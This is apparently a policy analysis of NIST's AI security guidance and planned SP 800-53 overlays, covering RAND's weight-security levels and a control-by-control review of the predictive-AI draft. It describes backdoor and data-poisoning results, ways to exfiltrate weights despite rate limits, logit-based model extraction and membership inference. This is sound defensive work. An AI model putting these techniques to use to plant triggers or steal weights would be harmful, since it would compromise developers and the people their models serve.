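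Clean training sometimes removes a backdoor. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), poisoning 2% of the examples that teach a model to refuse made the trigger work more than 90% of the time, but a later round of clean preference training deactivated the backdoor. The clean data was about harmlessness, so it probably corrected the behaviour that the poison had changed. Hu and colleagues also used preference data, but theirs was about safe conversation, which has little to do with whether an agent should run a script. If that explains the different results, developers can't count on general safety training to remove backdoors they don't know about.

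### Filters, records and what they can do

Even a filter under PW.3.1 that caught 99% of 500,000 poisoned documents would miss 5,000, twice as many as in the smallest experiment by Hu and colleagues. False alarms matter less, because a developer can accept losing one clean document in a thousand. But nobody could read all of those clean documents before they were discarded, since there could be more than 150,000 of them in a dataset as large as the one behind Souly and colleagues' biggest model.

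Provenance records are useful even though they can't certify that text is clean. They let a developer give less weight to anonymous sources and, if a source later turns out to be poisoned, identify the models trained on it. To identify those models, the developer needs the details of the training process that PS.3.1 recommends archiving. Booth and colleagues rate PS.3.1 as low priority, which seems too low for anyone who trains on web data.

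A developer who finds poisoned training data may have to retrain the model. RV.2.2 recommends considering the time and cost of rebuilding a model, and having criteria for when to stop using it or return to an earlier version. Returning to an earlier version only helps if that version predates the poisoning, and a backdoor introduced in the first stage of training will be in every later version.

Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check an agent's actions before it takes them, for example by running it in an isolated environment or requiring approval for risky commands. Those measures apply during deployment, which the overlays cover but SP 800-218A doesn't. NIST's outline for the overlays also includes a gap analysis for model poisoning.

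### Weights in storage and weights in use

Hashes work better for weights, because the developer produces the weights and can hash them as soon as training ends. Checking the hash later will reveal any change since then, accidental or malicious. It won't detect the effects of poisoned data used in training or prevent someone from copying the weights.

PS.1.3 is a high-priority task to protect all weights and configuration parameters from unauthorized access and modification. Developers should store them separately from training data and apply least privilege. They should monitor the integrity of all weights, but need to monitor confidentiality only for closed models, since anyone can download the weights of an open one. PS.1.3 also recommends extra measures in proportion to the risk, such as encryption, hashes, digital signatures, multi-party authorization (several people have to approve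 an action) and air-gapped environments, which have no connection to outside networks.

PS.1.1 limits access further by permitting only indirect access to weights. A researcher could query the model through an interface but could not open the file containing its weights. Booth and colleagues suggest considering whether to prevent all human access to weights. They also recommend storing reward models, which score a model's answers during training, separately from other models and data.

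In SP 800-53, three safeguards do most of this work:

- SC-28, Protection of Information at Rest, covers stored files, usually through encryption.
- AC-6, Least Privilege, limits which people and processes can reach them.
- SC-7(10), Prevent Exfiltration, is about stopping information from leaving, and includes regular tests of whether it can.

The moderate baseline contains SC-28 and AC-6 but not SC-7(10). NIST has drafted wording of AC-6 and SC-7(10) for predictive AI.

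Encryption in storage no longer protects the weights once the model goes into service. To produce each token of a reply, a server multiplies numbers derived from the conversation by the weights in each layer. Computing on encrypted numbers is far too slow for a large model, so the server decrypts the weights and keeps them in memory. A popular service does this on thousands of machines. Least privilege can keep most employees away from those machines, but the serving software must read every weight, so an attacker who takes over that software can read them too.

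One partial remedy is confidential computing, in which special hardware keeps data encrypted in memory and decrypts it only inside a protected area. The research organization RAND (2024) interviewed about 30 experts for its report on securing model weights and found overwhelming agreement that this was the right next step. The technology wasn't yet ready for production use in mid-2024.

RAND also describes the financial incentive for theft. It cites estimates of $78 million to train GPT-4 and nearly $200 million to train Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a stolen model would have cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

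### How long a terabyte takes to leave

Large models do have one property that helps the defender, which is their size. RAND assumes that the weights of leading models take up terabytes. Copying that much data over a network takes time, and a limit on outgoing traffic makes it take longer:

time in seconds = 8 × size in bytes ÷ rate in bits per second

A thief would need about 2.2 hours to copy out one terabyte at 1 gigabit per second, and about 93 days at 1 megabit per second. These rates are illustrative, and NIST sets no limit on transfer rates in SC-7(10) or PS.1.3.

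Text needs much less capacity. If a reply streams at 100 tokens per second and a token averages four characters, 1 megabit per second can carry about 300 replies at once. That might be enough for an internal research system, but a public service would need many such connections. A model that generates video would quickly use up the allowance.

Attackers can also get around the limit. If they control 100 machines that each have their own allowance, the 93 days shrink to about 22 hours, so the limit has to apply to the whole system. They could also compress the weights to a quarter of their size, with some loss of quality, and finish in 23 days, or carry the weights out on a disk. Even when the limit holds, it only helps if someone notices the theft within those three months.

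The experts RAND interviewed argued heatedly about such limits. Some considered them extremely useful and cheap, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate use. Judging by the arithmetic, their value seems to depend largely on the product. RAND includes limits on output rate from the fourth of its five security levels. It wants hardware to enforce them because an attacker who controls a server could switch off a software limit.

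### Copying a model through its answers

An attacker may be able to copy a model without stealing its weights file. In distillation, the attacker sends the model many prompts, records the answers and trains another model on them. The copy has different weights and is usually worse, but it can gain much of what made the original valuable. SC-7(10) does little to prevent this because answers are supposed to leave the system.

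In model extraction, attackers try to work out a model's weights from its outputs. They can do part of this with simple algebra. Before choosing a token, a language model gives a score to every token in its vocabulary. The scores are *s = Wh*, where *h* is an internal list of perhaps 5,000 numbers and *W* is the last layer of weights. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, the model produces 100,000 scores each time, but they depend on only the 5,000 numbers in *h*. An attacker who collects complete lists of scores for slightly more than 5,000 varied prompts will find that only 5,000 of the lists are independent. This reveals the model's internal width, and the lists together determine *W* up to a change of coordinates. The other layers remain hidden, and developers can make the attack much harder by withholding complete scores.

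RAND lists distillation and extraction among 38 ways to steal a model. Its experts agreed that nobody really knew how feasible AI-specific attacks were. One defence it lists is a cap on queries per account, although an attacker can open several accounts. PO.5.1 in SP 800-218A limits usage only during development. RV.1.1 recommends logging all inputs and outputs, which could help a developer spot a customer who is systematically copying the model.

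### RAND's five levels

PS.1.3 lists possible measures but doesn't specify which attackers they should stop. RAND defines five security levels (SL), each by the most capable attacker that a system at that level can probably defeat, and suggests measures for reaching each level.

| Level | Attacker to be stopped | Some of the measures for weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Basic access control, encryption where practical |
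| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted attempts | Weights kept only on servers, managed encryption keys, logs of sensitive access |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Interfaces that make copying hard, multi-party authorization, caps on queries |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits on output rate, confidential computing |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network, except for weights in production use |

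The examples in PS.1.3 span nearly the whole of RAND's scale. RAND expects some encryption at SL1 and multi-party authorization at SL3, but complete isolation only at SL5. Two companies could therefore both say they follow PS.1.3, even if one could stop a foreign intelligence service and the other could stop only an amateur attacker.

RAND includes compliance with NIST's SSDF in SL2 and with SP 800-171, NIST's requirements for protecting sensitive government information held by contractors, in SL3. In RAND's view, following the SSDF is one part of defending against ordinary professional hackers, and defending against a state requires much more.

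### Where developers place themselves

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4 of which took effect on 8 July, uses RAND's scale in its recommendations to the industry. It recommends security roughly equal to SL4 for AI that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons, and for AI that could automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams. For the weapons risk, however, Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as its own "AI Safety Level 3" (ASL-3). It does not commit to SL4 unilaterally, arguing that if careful developers stopped to add protections, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

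ASL-3 and SL3 belong to different scales. Anthropic introduced ASL-3 with its model Claude Opus 4. The company's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes two aims, preventing catastrophic misuse of the models and protecting their weights from theft.

Outside observers have also assessed the labs. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, estimates that most leading labs are finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with a few perhaps starting on parts of SL4. She adds that none of this is public. The newsletter article *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts leading companies at roughly SL3. If either estimate is right, their weights are not safe from a capable state.

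Cloud providers also hold model weights in their data centres. An online essay, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argues that Amazon, Google and Microsoft process Claude's weights in ordinary data centres, where Anthropic probably can't verify who has physical access to the machines. The argument relies partly on product announcements, since outsiders can't inspect the servers. Still, it raises a difficulty for AC-6 and PS.1.3, because a developer can restrict its own staff's access but has to rely on contracts and the provider's records when it comes to a cloud provider's staff.

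RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable. According to *Securing AI from exfiltration*, the SL5 Task Force is now building prototypes and trying to turn SL5 into a standard that companies could adopt.

### Should NIST set a level?

The argument against NIST's approach is that it lets each company decide which attackers to defend against. RAND observes that general frameworks have moved from fixed levels to letting each organization define its own needs, and warns that organizations can then reach very different ideas of what counts as secure. RAND considers this flexibility reasonable when a company mainly risks its own money, but a problem when a failure would harm society. For example, thieves could use a stolen model to develop a weapon and harm people who had no say in the developer's risk assessment.

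There are good reasons to leave the level open, though. SP 800-218A is for every producer of generative AI, from the largest labs to the furniture retailer, and SL4 would be far more than the retailer needs. A fixed list can also distract a security team from the weaknesses of its own system, a risk that RAND acknowledges. The experts disagreed most about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, and others thought that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. If NIST had written one of these opinions into its guidance in 2024, the guidance might have been wrong.

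RAND doesn't tell organizations which level to reach either. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extend the levels to the know-how behind AI models, which is even harder to protect than weights because it can leak in a conversation. They call their framework descriptive: an organization decides what to protect and from whom, and the framework describes the security measures that would probably require. An organization might reasonably choose the fourth level for its weights and only the second for its know-how.

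The real difference is that RAND's levels have names. A customer or regulator can ask a company whether it meets SL3 and dispute the answer, but would find little to dispute in a claim that its practices are "risk-proportionate" under PS.1.3. NIST could fix this without imposing a level on anyone or changing anything for the retailer, by recommending that developers of the most capable models state which attackers they intend to stop and which measures they rely on.

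### The planned overlay for AI developers

The obvious place for such a recommendation is IR 8605C, which NIST (2026) plans to call *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems: Security Controls for AI Developers*. NIST plans to release it fourth, after the overview and the overlays for predictive and generative AI. NIST intends to match SP 800-53 controls with the practices in SP 800-218A and with draft AI 800-1, its guidance on preventing misuse of powerful models. NIST describes this work as "resources pending", and the overlay will be optional, like the others.

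Matching the documents would save developers some work. A company that already implements SC-28 and AC-6 could see which parts of PS.1.3 it has covered, and an assessor could use the existing test procedures for those controls. But matching alone wouldn't settle how often the company should test for exfiltration under SC-7(10), or whether it should include its training data under SR-4. An overlay can specify such details, but until NIST publishes a draft of IR 8605C, developers have to decide them themselves.

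## How an SP 800-53 overlay for AI systems is put together

NIST has not drafted the developers' overlay yet, but it has explained how it plans to write the whole series. For each way of using AI, NIST works out how someone could attack the system, looks for SP 800-53 controls that would help, and adds advice on applying them to a model. Two of the project's leads, Pillitteri and Vassilev (2025), described the method in their September 2025 webinar presentation, *Learn about the New NIST SP 800-53 Control Overlays*. The January 2026 outline applies the method to predictive AI.

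### Five use cases, four overlays

NIST (2025) released a concept paper on 14 August 2025 that proposed five use cases. In January it organized them into four overlays by covering single agents and groups of agents in the same volume. An introductory volume precedes the overlays.

| Volume, in planned order of release | Subject | What it is meant to cover |
|---|---|---|
| IR 8605 | Overview and methodology | Background, assumptions and how to use the overlays |
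| IR 8605A | Using and fine-tuning predictive AI | Forecasting equipment failures, screening job applicants |
| IR 8605B | Adapting and using generative AI | Staff using a language model to summarize documents or analyse data |
| IR 8605C | Security controls for AI developers | Controls matched to SP 800-218A and draft AI 800-1 |
| IR 8605D | Using AI agents | One agent, or several working together |

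The use cases specify where the model runs and where its data comes from, because both affect which controls make sense. In the generative case, the model runs either on the organization's own servers or on a supplier's. It uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up relevant material from internal files, the web or both and adds it to the prompt. An organization can restrict access to a model on its own servers but has to rely on a contract when the model runs on a supplier's. An attacker can plant text on a web page much more easily than in an internal file.

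For predictive AI, NIST cut its original four variations to two, each covering both kinds of hosting. In one, a company uses its own sensor data to predict when machines will fail and to issue work orders automatically. In the other, a model scores résumés that anyone can submit. The company later updates the first model with the repairs that machines actually needed, and the second with the results of interviews and hires. An attacker who can influence those results may therefore be able to influence the next version of the model.

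An organization that uses several kinds of AI can apply several overlays at once. NIST used generative AI as the example in its webinar, but predictive AI now comes first in the series and agents come last. That order is unfortunate for the many companies that already give agents access to their systems.

### From an attack to a control

The September slides and the January outline divide the work slightly differently. Combined, and applied to the résumé model, the steps are:

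1. NIST chooses a use case, here a company that scores applicants with predictive AI.
2. It assesses the risk that AI adds, considering threats, vulnerabilities, likelihood and impact. A stolen password threatens any recruitment software, but an applicant can only word a résumé to trick the model if there is a model.
3. It finds the attack in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning and maps it to controls that could prevent or reveal it.
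4. It identifies the controls that the company should already have, which for now means the whole moderate baseline.
5. It tailors controls to the use case by filling in parameters, changing the control text or adding to the discussion.

Some baseline controls stay in the overlay after step 4. Five of the eleven controls and enhancements that NIST worked through in January are in the moderate baseline, and NIST kept them because AI changes how an organization should apply them. The overlay can also include an enhancement without its base control, on the assumption that the organization already applies the base control to the underlying IT system.

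Each entry in the overlay first shows whether the control is in the moderate baseline and which phases of the AI life cycle it applies to: training, deployment, maintenance or all of them. The assumptions and the tailoring come next, followed by the codes of the relevant attacks.

NIST listed another 48 controls and enhancements that it might add to the predictive overlay. It called these "parking lot" controls in the slides for its *Cyber AI Profile Workshop* (2026) and asked participants whether there was a "magic number" of controls that would keep the overlay usable.

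Pillitteri and Vassilev's method ends with a gap analysis, which compares the controls an organization already runs with the ones its AI system needs. NIST can't do this for every organization, so the published overlays will use the moderate baseline in place of an organization's actual controls. An organization needs to do its own analysis to get an accurate answer.

### What the attack codes mean

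Step 3 is based on the taxonomy in *Adversarial Machine Learning*. Hamin and colleagues published the current edition in March 2025. The taxonomy classifies attacks by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

An attack can take place during training or after deployment. Data poisoning happens during training. In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the inputs to a deployed model without changing the model itself, as when a job applicant words a résumé to mislead the model screening it. Some attackers know the model's weights and design, while others see only its outputs.

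The attacker's capabilities matter most for choosing controls. Least privilege under AC-6 helps against an attacker who needs to change the model file. It doesn't stop an applicant who attacks the model through a résumé, because the company invites applicants to send résumés. For that attack, the company has to rely on testing the model and monitoring its scores.

Each attack has a code that starts with NISTAML, and the digits after the point show which group it belongs to:

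- .01: attacks on availability, which make a system slow or useless
- .02: attacks on integrity, which make it give wrong or misleading results
- .03: attacks on privacy, which reveal training data or details of the model
- .04: misuse, which gets a generative model to produce what its developer tried to prevent
- .05: supply chain attacks, which tamper with a model or component before the user receives it

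Evasion, for example, has the code NISTAML.022. The code doesn't show the stage or the capabilities the attack requires, so readers have to look those up in the taxonomy.

Because the groups mostly follow the attacker's goal, one technique can have several codes. Model poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the model itself, is .011 when the aim is to make the model useless, .026 when the aim is to make it misbehave in a particular way, and .051 when it happens in the supply chain. This makes it easy to leave a relevant code out of a control's entry. The outline's entry for AC-6, for example, cites .011 but not .026, although the same access limits would stop an attacker from changing the model for either purpose. NIST should probably add .026 before it publishes a draft.

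### Eleven controls against model poisoning

At the webinar, Pillitteri and Vassilev listed 13 risks for generative AI, including prompt injection and leaks from users' conversations. They used model poisoning as an example, describing it as intentional corruption that can make a model behave incorrectly, introduce bias, hide a backdoor or degrade performance. They listed 11 controls and enhancements that might help against it.

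For the gap analysis, the slides have a column for the controls an organization already runs, but it contains questions instead of answers. Suppose an insurance company has downloaded an open-weight model, fine-tuned it on its own servers and given it to staff for summarizing claims. Its answers might look like this:

| Control | Lowest baseline that includes it | What the insurer already does | What the model still needs |
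|---|---|---|---|
| AC-6, Least Privilege | Moderate | Limits staff and server accounts | Limits on which people and programs can replace the model |
| CM-2, Baseline Configuration | Low | Records its approved servers and software | A record of the approved model version and settings |
| CM-3, Configuration Change Control | Moderate | Reviews software updates before installing them | Review before anyone fine-tunes or swaps the model |
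| SC-28, Protection of Information at Rest | Moderate | Encrypts the claims database | Protection for model files and fine-tuning data |
| SC-32, System Partitioning | None | Nothing | Separate machines for fine-tuning and the live service |
| SI-3, Malicious Code Protection | Low | Runs antivirus software on servers | Scans of downloaded model files |
| SI-4, System Monitoring | Low | Watches for unusual logins and traffic | Alerts when the summaries change unexpectedly |
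| SI-7, Software, Firmware, and Information Integrity | Moderate | Detects changes to operating systems and applications | The same protection for weights |
| SI-7(1), Integrity Checks | Moderate | Checks applications when they start | A check whenever the service loads the model |
| SI-10, Information Input Validation | Moderate | Checks the format of claim forms | Checks on fine-tuning examples |
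| SR-3, Supply Chain Controls and Processes | Low | Vets software vendors | Vetting of the model's publisher |

If the insurer has implemented the moderate baseline, it already has ten of the eleven controls by name and lacks only SC-32, but every row of the table has an entry in the last column. Pillitteri and Vassilev note that organizations don't apply every control to every component, and they ask where existing controls address AI risks and where they don't. A gap analysis that only compares lists of control numbers would miss most of the insurer's problems.

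Even after the insurer fills every gap, most of these controls protect the model only after it arrives, so they won't remove a backdoor that is already in the download. SR-3 also covers what happens before then, but vetting a publisher reveals little about the web pages it used for training. The list in the slides ends with an ellipsis, so NIST didn't present it as complete. SR-4 (Provenance) and CA-8 (Penetration Testing) would be sensible additions, and both are among the 48 candidates for the predictive overlay.

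### A new taxonomy before the first overlay

On 9 November 2026, Hamin and colleagues published a draft of the taxonomy's next edition, SP 2400-102 E2026, with comments due by 18 December. In its announcement, NIST (2026) describes the draft as focused on attacks on AI agents and ways to mitigate them. Besides the general index of attacks, the draft has a new index of attacks on agents, so that other documents can refer to those attacks precisely.

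All eleven worked entries in the overlay outline cite the 2025 codes, and in early December the NIST project page still listed the 2025 edition as a source for the overlays. Each entry gives the edition next to the code, so readers could still trace a reference if a later edition renumbered the attacks. Renumbering would also be easy to handle, because NIST plans to release the finished overlays as data through its online reference tool as well as in reports, and it could publish a table matching old codes to new ones.

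Broadening an attack's definition or adding an attack would create more work for NIST, because it chose its controls for the attacks in the 2025 edition. It would have to repeat the mapping and check whether the same controls still help. This matters least for predictive AI, because the draft concentrates on agents. The agent overlay may benefit from coming last, since NIST can start from the new index instead of converting an overlay based on the old one.

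NIST intends to finish the overlays in 2027, and the 2026 edition could be final by then. If NIST publishes the predictive overlay with 2025 codes, it may have to update the references almost immediately.

### Missed dates

NIST has missed several dates for the overlays. In a talk on 17 June 2025, Martin Stanley, an AI and cybersecurity researcher at NIST, said he expected an SP 800-53 overlay "over the next six months to a year", according to GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST to Release New AI Cybersecurity Guidance as Federal Use Expands* (2025).

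NIST did not release a public draft that year, and it missed both of its later targets for one. The workshop NIST had planned for the end of 2025 took place on 14 January 2026, and participants discussed the annotated outline because there was no full draft.

NIST plans to revise the early volumes as it learns from the later ones. It has not released a first draft almost a year after the outline, so its 2027 date for finishing the series looks optimistic.

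Organizations can use the method without waiting for the series, because the taxonomy and the control catalogue are both public. The insurer could do its gap analysis with those alone. With the overlays, it would not have to choose the controls itself and would have a common reference to use with suppliers and assessors.

### Is AI just "fancy software"?

The overlay project is based on the premise that AI systems need mostly the same controls as other software. At the January workshop, Victoria Pillitteri, a supervisory computer scientist at NIST, summarized the view that AI is "smart software, fancy software with a little bit extra". According to OODA Loop's *NIST’s AI guidance pushes cybersecurity boundaries*, she said security teams should adapt what they already know instead of starting from scratch.

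There is a good practical case for building on SP 800-53. Many organizations already use it, employ people who understand it and have procedures for planning and assessing its controls. According to NIST's workshop slides, security professionals said that their chief security officers are busy with daily operations, and that they want NIST to build on existing frameworks and identify what is new. The slides also record that security training and AI training overlap very little. A separate catalogue for AI would need new assessment procedures and people who understand both fields, who are scarce.

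The first objection is in NIST's own concept paper, which Cybersecurity Dive quotes as saying that AI systems "introduce different security challenges than traditional software", even though they are mostly software. The workshop slides include questions that conventional controls don't easily address, such as how to handle a system that can give different results for the same input and who is accountable for its decisions. They also describe some threats to agents as familiar from other software and others as resulting from connecting a model's outputs to software tools.

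People outside NIST raised similar concerns, mainly about the draft CSF profile. Commenters wanted more guidance on tool use, systems with several agents, and testing and tracking AI in ways that auditors can check. According to NIST's account of the workshop, participants said that agents may need special treatment and reported trouble testing and managing AI systems. They also asked NIST not to make the profile too specific, because the technology changes quickly. If the profile stays general, the overlays are the natural place for detailed advice.

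Nearly all the controls in the model-poisoning example come from an ordinary baseline, which supports NIST's view of which controls to use. The example is weaker evidence that those controls work as well on a model, since an organization could implement all of them correctly and still run a model with a backdoor.

Reusing existing controls also limits how much the overlays can require. In the outline's eleven worked entries, NIST changed no control text and filled in a parameter in only one, RA-5 (vulnerability scanning). All the other AI advice is in the discussions, which don't add requirements. An assessor who follows SP 800-53A could therefore pass an organization that ignores most of that advice. If NIST moved the important parts into the control text, it would have to give assessors new things to test and would lose some of the convenience that justified using SP 800-53. The change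 seems worthwhile where a model needs a safeguard that ordinary software doesn't, such as retesting after retraining.

NIST's outline invites suggestions for controls that aren't in SP 800-53, and at the workshop NIST asked whether to use the overlays, the catalogue itself or companion resources to fill gaps. It also asked how to keep the catalogue stable while AI risks change. New requirements that apply only to AI fit better in an overlay, because adding them to the catalogue would burden everyone who uses it for other systems, such as payroll.

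### Starting from the moderate baseline

In September 2025, Pillitteri and Vassilev assumed only that an organization had a security programme with an explicit risk tolerance, had implemented the controls it selected, and was assessing and monitoring them. By January 2026, NIST also assumed that the organization had implemented the moderate baseline.

This helps an organization that has taken a moderate-impact system through authorization. Its staff know the controls, its assessors have procedures for them, and it can reuse much of the evidence when it adds a model. Assessors can then concentrate on what the model changes.

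The assumption is less realistic for other organizations. The moderate baseline contains nearly 300 controls and enhancements, and a private company that adopts SP 800-53 voluntarily may have implemented only some of them. An organization that rated its system as low impact and implemented only the low baseline would have four of the eleven safeguards against model poisoning (CM-2, SI-3, SI-4 and SR-3). It would lack AC-6 and SI-7, which do the most to stop or detect someone replacing the model. Workshop participants asked for implementation-level help for smaller organizations, which are the least likely to have the whole moderate baseline in place.

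The assumption can also mislead an organization that does have the baseline. A company may have implemented AC-6 years ago for its staff and servers without applying it to the account that runs its training pipeline. An overlay that treats the control as "already implemented" might discourage the company from checking that account. The new discussion reduces this risk for baseline controls that NIST tailors, but not for those it leaves out.

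NIST says in a footnote to the outline that it intends to revisit the assumption in light of feedback. In the workshop session on overlays, it asked whether the moderate baseline covers the risks of AI systems and where it might miss new ones.

The outline also allows an overlay that doesn't depend on any baseline. This would suit organizations without a baseline, but it would be much longer and repeat material that federal agencies already follow. Writing a separate overlay for each impact level would multiply the work of a project that is already late.

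It would be better for each overlay to list the specific controls it depends on. For model poisoning, these could be the ten that the insurer already had. A small company could check ten controls in an afternoon and see which to put in place first. An agency with the full baseline would only need to confirm that those controls cover the model.

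## The draft overlay for predictive AI, control by control

NIST's January outline contains the only control text so far for any of the AI overlays. It has entries for eleven controls and enhancements, all for predictive AI, which in NIST's usage means applying statistics and machine learning to past data to forecast something, such as whether a pump will fail.

Some of the eleven controls protect the maintenance model, which reads a company's own sensors, much better than they protect the hiring model, which reads résumés from the public.

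### The parts of an entry

The entry for RA-5, Vulnerability Monitoring and Scanning, shows the format:

- *Moderate baseline:* yes.
- *Life-cycle phase:* continuous, meaning all phases.
- *Assumptions:* the organization can build on the scanning tools and processes it already has.
- *Tailoring:* a value for one parameter, and a discussion of what to scan in an AI system.
- *Attack codes:* NISTAML.024 (targeted poisoning, which changes a model's predictions for a few chosen cases) and NISTAML.026 (model poisoning).

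The format also allows for rewording a control or suggesting related ones, but NIST did neither in the eleven entries.

| Control | Moderate baseline | Phases | Attacks cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC-6, Least Privilege | Yes | Continuous | Model poisoning, data poisoning |
| CM-2, Baseline Configuration | Yes | Training, maintenance | Targeted poisoning, model poisoning |
| CM-4, Impact Analyses | Yes | Continuous | Evasion |
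| RA-5, Vulnerability Monitoring and Scanning | Yes | Continuous | Targeted poisoning, model poisoning |
| SA-11(2), Threat Modeling and Vulnerability Analyses | No | Training, deployment | Data poisoning, evasion, supply chain attacks |
| SA-15(1), Quality Metrics | No | Training, deployment | Evasion |
| SA-15(8), Reuse of Threat and Vulnerability Information | No | Training, deployment, maintenance | Evasion |
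| SC-5(3), Detection and Monitoring | No | Deployment, maintenance | Model extraction |
| SC-7(10), Prevent Exfiltration | No | Deployment, maintenance | Model extraction and three attacks that reveal training data |
| SI-3(8), Detect Unauthorized Commands | No | Continuous | Model poisoning |
| SI-4(2), Automated Tools and Mechanisms for Real-Time Analysis | Yes | Continuous | Model extraction |

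The taxonomy by Hamin and colleagues has codes for 15 specific attacks on predictive AI, and the eleven entries cite ten of them. Two of the five uncited attacks are "clean-label" attacks, in which the attacker supplies training examples but someone else labels them. Job applicants are in that position, because they write the résumés and the company records who did well. NIST may cover these attacks when it adds more controls.

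### Who and what can change the model

In the draft discussion of AC-6, NIST suggests separate identities for the training pipeline, the service that makes predictions and the tools that monitor the model, with each account limited to specific datasets, model files and computing resources. The service that scores résumés needs to read the hiring model but not change it. If it shares an account with the training pipeline, an attacker who breaks into the public-facing service can replace the model.

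Under CM-2, an organization keeps an up-to-date record of its system's approved setup. The draft extends this record to machine learning libraries, model architectures, data pipelines and "dynamic models". Retraining changes the hiring model even when nobody installs new software, so each version needs its own record. NIST lists training and maintenance as the phases for CM-2 but leaves out deployment, which is odd because the deployed version is the one that affects applicants.

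CM-4 requires the organization to analyse how a change would affect security and privacy before making it. The draft adds model behaviour to that analysis, because a minor configuration change can introduce bias or make predictions less accurate. Suppose the company replaces the software that extracts text from résumés, and the new version skips the right-hand column of two-column layouts. Many applicants now get lower scores, even though the model hasn't changed. The entry cites evasion, which is loosely relevant because an update can make a model easier to evade.

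### Finding weaknesses before release

Under RA-5 in the catalogue, NIST lets organizations decide how often to scan for vulnerabilities and how quickly to fix them. The draft specifies only when to scan: at deployment, after significant changes to the model or pipeline, and at intervals the organization chooses. Scanners are good at finding known flaws in software libraries, but a model can be poisoned even if its libraries have no flaws. Some tools inspect the model itself for backdoors, but Hamin and colleagues note that most backdoor defences are for image classifiers and assume a fixed trigger pattern.

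The three SA enhancements apply to developers. SA-11(2) requires them to model threats and analyse vulnerabilities during development and testing, and the draft extends this to datasets and training tools. SA-15(1) requires them to define quality metrics at the start of development and provide evidence of meeting them. NIST suggests metrics for the reliability of training data and for resilience against known attacks.

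Under SA-15(8), developers learn from threats to similar systems, and the draft extends this to earlier predictive AI deployments. An attack on VirusTotal, a service that classifies malicious files, is a useful precedent for the hiring model. According to Hamin and colleagues, attackers submitted many slightly different samples of one ransomware family, and the service began to misclassify that family. The attackers were relying on the service to keep learning from new submissions, as the hiring model does.

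NIST assumes the same methods for all three, whether the developer is an in-house team or an outside vendor. A company that rents its hiring model would need a contract that gives it the vendor's threat analysis and test results.

NIST assigns SA-11(2) and SA-15(1) to the training and deployment phases but not to maintenance, when the company updates the hiring model with the results of interviews. Read literally, the draft has no quality check before an update. NIST may intend retraining to count as training, but it hasn't yet defined the phases. Adding maintenance to both entries would remove the doubt.

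### Watching a model in use

SC-5(3) covers detecting denial-of-service attacks, which overload a system until it stops working. The draft adds uncontrolled queries and data that corrupts the model or lowers its performance. It also covers outages that an organization causes itself by letting a model retrain without limits. In the maintenance case, a faulty sensor could set off constant retraining that uses up the computing power needed for predictions. NIST cites model extraction here, although energy-latency attacks (NISTAML.014), which the taxonomy lists as a kind of availability attack, are a better match.

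SC-7(10) normally concerns files leaving a network, but the draft also covers information leaked through a model's answers. It cites membership inference, among other attacks, in which an attacker determines whether a particular record was in the training data. Models tend to make smaller errors on examples they trained on, so the attacker checks whether the error on that record is below a threshold. An employer might use this attack on another company's hiring model to find out whether one of its staff had applied there. The attack requires access to the model's output, so the hiring company can prevent much of it by keeping scores private.

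The draft also recommends testing whether an attacker can plant data that makes later extraction easier. It supports this with a sentence from the taxonomy's chapter on generative AI, but the advice also applies to predictive AI. Hamin and colleagues cite research in which poisoning helped attackers infer facts about a training set as a whole, such as the share of people with a sensitive attribute.

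NIST leaves training out of the phases for SC-7(10) because it assumes that exfiltration may do less harm during training and that ordinary IT methods may prevent it. This assumption is weak for the hiring model, because its training data consists of applicants' files. A thief who copies those files can see whose data was used without membership inference.

SI-4(2) requires automated tools that analyse events in near real time. It strengthens SI-4, under which organizations monitor for attacks and unauthorized connections (The Art of Service, *NIST SP 800-53 Rev 5 MODERATE*). The draft adds monitoring of the training data, the algorithms and the model's responses. If someone submits sixty versions of one résumé to find out which gets an interview, the submissions would register as ordinary web traffic on a network monitor, but a tool that compares résumés could raise an alert. The discussion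 mentions poisoning and evasion, but the entry cites only model extraction.

### Unauthorized commands in a résumé

SI-3(8) is the hardest of the eleven to apply to a model. It covers operating system commands that pass through the kernel, the core of the operating system, which programs call on to open files or start other programs. As csf.tools' *SI-3* sets out, the organization lists the forbidden commands and the hardware to watch, then chooses whether to issue a warning, record the command or block it. According to the catalogue's discussion in myctrl.tools' *SI-3(8) Detect Unauthorized Commands*, the control can also be applied to other critical interfaces, such as those with virtual machines and privileged applications.

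In the overlay, NIST applies the control to a model's inputs. Software that takes in data should check it for system commands, much as websites check for SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form and the site's database executes them. But a typical hiring model turns the words of a résumé into numbers and calculates a score, so it never runs a command in the text. A filter for commands would also flag honest applicants, since a Linux administrator may well list commands on a résumé.

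NIST acknowledges that such commands may not be able to run, but argues that an attacker can still learn from the system's response to them. That is a good reason to log the commands, but not to reject the application.

The original control is useful for the machines around the model. A malicious PDF might exploit a flaw in the software that opens résumés to start another program, and a downloaded model file might contain code that runs on loading. Kernel-level monitoring could detect both. NIST would do better to keep SI-3(8) for these cases, cite NISTAML.051 (supply chain poisoning), and move the advice on inputs to SI-10, Information Input Validation.

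The other borrowed controls mostly fit better because their wording is broader. The phrase "analyze changes to the system" in CM-4 can easily include a change to a model, whereas SI-3(8) refers to a particular mechanism that models don't use.

### What an assessor can enforce

NIST did not change the text of the eleven controls, so the RA-5 parameter is the only new wording that an assessor can enforce. The rest of the advice is in the discussions, which are guidance.

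Suppose the hiring company last scanned for vulnerabilities on 10 March and updates its model on 1 April. If it has adopted the draft parameter for RA-5, an assessor can record a failure as soon as the new model goes live without another scan. The company could still argue that the update wasn't "significant", a word NIST doesn't define.

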